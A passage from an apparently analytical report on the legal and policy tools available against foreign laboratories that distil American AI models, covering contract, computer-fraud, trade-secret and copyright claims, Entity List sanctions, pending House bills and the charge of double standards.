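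In February 2025, Microsoft named four people it accused of developing the tools: Arian Yadegarnia in Iran, Alan Krysiak in the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam. It had traced others to Austria, Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, and two more to Illinois and Florida. It kept the Americans' names secret to protect possible criminal investigations. For the same reason, it dropped its civil claims against the one in Illinois, whom the court could have reached more easily than the people abroad.

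Little is public about what happened next. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes the seizure of the group's domains and the loss of its revenue, but mentions no judgment, damages or arrests. It does report punishments in other cases. In February 2026, for example, an Egyptian court sentenced members of a phishing group to two to three years in prison, 15 months after Microsoft announced the seizure of that group's domains. Those sentences required a government willing to prosecute people in its own country, and Microsoft may not find one in Iran.

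A US court can act against property even when its owner never appears in court. In *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 1-18* (2014), the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, entered a default judgment against a defendant and had Microsoft send the injunction to the companies providing the domains. But the court cannot recall copies of de3u that people have already downloaded, and it has little power to collect money abroad. English courts generally won't enforce a foreign judgment against someone who was not in the foreign country and took no part in the case. British law also forbids enforcing tripled damages, which Microsoft requested under RICO.

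### Breach of contract and computer fraud

Reuters noted in November 2026 that distillation itself is not illegal. A developer suing a laboratory would have to show that the laboratory broke some other law in obtaining or using the model's answers. American courts do not seem to have decided such a case, so the best guidance comes from rulings on web scraping, borrowed passwords and stolen code.

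To win a claim for breach of contract, the developer must prove that the laboratory agreed to its terms, broke them and caused a loss. The terms are usually clear, since the leading developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. Proving who agreed to them is harder. If Alibaba used fraudulent accounts, Anthropic would have to show that the people who opened them were acting for Alibaba. SenseTime bought its transcripts from vendors, so it may never have agreed to any developer's terms.

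A laboratory could also argue that copyright law overrides the contract. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, which collects data from websites, ruling that X could not use its terms to control the copying of posts whose copyright its users owned. Anthropic and OpenAI have likewise given customers whatever rights exist in a model's answers. But in 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted the use of an uncopyrightable telephone directory, so another judge might well enforce a ban on distillation.

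Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the developer must show that someone entered its computers, or a part of them that was off limits, without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken it because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account who trains a model on the answers breaches the terms of service without violating the Act.

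Developers have a better case when a laboratory ignores a ban. In 2016, an appeals court in California held that Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to enter Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network address. Anthropic could strengthen a future claim by writing to a laboratory before suing, because it would then have evidence that the laboratory knew its access had been revoked. A ban on an anonymous account doesn't provide that evidence.

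### Trade secrets and copyright

A trade-secret claim requires that someone used improper means to obtain valuable information that its owner had taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights fit that description of the information, and its hidden reasoning probably does too. Its ordinary answers are a poor fit because the developer sells them. The law also permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, and a laboratory could describe distillation that way.

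The developer's best precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), about a company that sold life-insurance quotes. The defendants used software to collect millions of quotes from its website. A federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking so many could amount to stealing the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Anthropic could make the same argument about 151 million exchanges with Claude.

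It would then have to link those exchanges to what the laboratory's own model can do. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese business news site, identifies this as the main weakness of trade-secret law against distillation. The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how difficult this link is to establish without the laboratory's training data. A court could order the laboratory to hand over that data, but China's Data Security Law could obstruct the handover.

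A lawsuit would also let the defendant question the developer. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* describes how Russian defendants tried to use a US case to learn about Google's defences. The court ruled against them for trying to mislead it. A laboratory sued for copying could similarly ask how Anthropic detects it, and the answer would help the laboratory avoid detection.

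But American courts can sometimes hold Chinese companies liable. In 2024, an appeals court in Chicago ruled that Motorola could recover damages for stolen trade secrets on the Chinese radio maker Hytera's worldwide sales, because Hytera had marketed the products in the United States. Alibaba also has American business to lose, but a laboratory that only publishes weights for download may have very little.

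Copyright is probably the weakest of the four theories. The developer must own the copyright in the text that the laboratory copied, but US copyright protects only works with a human author, as an appeals court in Washington confirmed in 2025. A model's answer may have no human author, and any rights in it may belong to the customer. Copyright also does not protect the skills and methods that a student model learns from its teacher.

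Even if the developer owned the answers, the laboratory could claim fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts have ruled both ways on this defence. In February 2025, a Delaware judge rejected it from Ross Intelligence, which had used a competitor's legal summaries to train its search tool. Four months later, a California judge held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic's pirated copies were not. Microsoft's circumvention claim against Storm-2139 avoids most of these problems because it relies on the copyright in Azure's software.

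Microsoft's methods would work better against the resellers that supply a laboratory than against the laboratory itself. internetcases' *Computer Crime* describes a New York ruling of May 2026 in another Microsoft case, against people who used shell companies and forged identity documents. Microsoft had already revoked more than 200 of their security certificates without stopping them, and the court treated this as a reason to let Microsoft seize their domain. Anthropic's repeated bans could support a similar order against a shadow API. But tens of thousands of relay servers are in operation, so such orders would work only against the largest sellers or their main suppliers.

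### The Entity List and sanctions

The US government can act against a laboratory without proving a case in court. Its main tool is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. BIS often refuses these licences. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government in mid-November to add laboratories implicated in distillation to the list.

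Anthropic accuses SenseTime and Zhipu of copying Claude in 2026, although both were already on the Entity List for other reasons. BIS added SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 over its alleged help to China's military. Being on the list makes American chips harder to buy, but the US government has never settled whether answering an API request counts as an export. The threat of being listed also deters companies less once they are on the list.

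Blocking sanctions are more severe. They freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it, so they could stop an American cloud platform from serving a laboratory even if no export took place. Enforcing them would still require identifying customers who use false names. Sanctions on Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest campaign, would also hurt American investors and the many American businesses that buy goods through its websites, and China has promised to retaliate. The threat is therefore more credible against a small reseller than against Alibaba.

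### The bills before Congress

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Republicans, introduced the main bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April 2026. It would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign organisations that had carried out "model extraction attacks" on American closed models. The department would publish their names, and the president could impose blocking sanctions on them.

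As introduced, the bill treats the unauthorised extraction of a model's abilities to build or improve another model as an attack if any one of three things is true:

- The user gets around technical, contractual, identity or geographic restrictions.
- The user relies on fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
- The user breaks terms that specifically forbid training another model on the answers.

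Officials could infer the purpose from the number and pattern of requests, the coordinated use of many accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic has used these kinds of evidence in its own attributions. The bill also covers foreign businesses that knowingly sell accounts to barred users, with an exception for services that only help people in places like China reach the open internet. Most shadow APIs that sell Claude in China would probably qualify for sanctions.

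The bill would require a government committee to vote on whether to add an attacker to the Entity List, but only for attacks that took place after the State Department finished its assessment. This is less strict than the bill's supporters sometimes suggest. Alibaba's campaign of May to July 2026 could lead to sanctions but would not by itself force a vote. The committee handling the bill later amended it, so these details may have changed.

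FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supports the bill because it thinks China uses distillation to get around limits on chip exports. That argument is only partly convincing, since a laboratory still needs chips to train a student model. Hansen argues more modestly that slowing the copiers would give American companies more time to develop AI safely.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection in April. 虎嗅网 reported in July that the whole House had passed it, but this appears to be a mistake. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), published later that month, mentions only the committee's approval, and in November Hansen was still calling for the bill to pass. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to start again.

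The same deadline applies to the AI Cyber Defense Act, proposed by Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides. The bill would have NIST, the government's standards agency, define a distillation attack and write voluntary advice on preventing one (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It concerns attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and contains no sanctions.

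Harrigan believes China is deliberately staying six to twelve months behind American companies, at 5 to 10% of their cost, until they run short of money and China can overtake them. K3's new design suggests that Moonshot is doing more than waiting, though copying saves a lab money.

### Whether the main bill would catch ordinary research

何 reports that critics of the Huizenga bill object most to its reliance on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. Because breaking these terms can be enough to make someone an attacker under the bill, a developer could widen the scope of a federal sanctions law by editing the terms on its website.

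The bill also sets no minimum number of requests, and its definition of an "entity of concern" includes a foreigner from any country who carries out an attack. Suppose a student in Toronto pays for an account in her own name, collects 5,000 answers and trains a small model on them for her thesis. If the developer's terms forbid this, the wording would let the State Department put her on the same public list as Alibaba, while an American student who did the same would be exempt.

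The government would be unlikely to pursue her, and the bill excludes any training that the developer permits. But researchers would still depend on the goodwill of companies whose models they may want to criticise. The critics propose limiting the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and explicitly protecting safety research and open-source development. With these changes, the bill would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described, so it would lose little.

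Critics also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against everyone it names, since the list could otherwise rest on accusations from the companies' American competitors. Publishing the evidence would let outsiders check it. They could spot the September advisory's impossible dates for DeepSeek only because the agencies had published their list of models. The bill would bar the State Department from revealing a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission, but a summary could leave out the details that would help copiers.

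### The charge of double standards

American developers trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission, and then wrote terms that forbid others from training on the models' outputs. Microsoft has been on both sides of this argument. While its case against Storm-2139 was pending, it and OpenAI were defending a copyright suit from *The New York Times*. Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reports that in the two companies' internal documents, a Microsoft director called AI training on news articles "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". The court unsealed the documents in September 2026, according to *AI Copyright Defense Hurt by Microsoft's Own Theft Quote* (Mills, 2026).

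Developers can reply that publishers and authors have their own remedies, as the authors who settled with Anthropic showed, and that one company's wrongdoing does not excuse another's. They can also point to safety, since a student model may lack the original's safeguards. Both replies are fair, but neither justifies letting a company learn from a novelist's published work without asking while forbidding a competitor to learn from an answer it has paid for.

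The ruling on Anthropic's books suggests a more consistent position, because the judge considered the training separately from how Anthropic obtained the books. Under the same approach to distillation, a developer could sue anyone who used stolen keys or false identities, as Microsoft did in Virginia, but a competitor that bought its answers openly would be liable at most for breach of contract. Huizenga's bill goes further and would allow sanctions against a foreign company even if it used its real name and paid for every answer.
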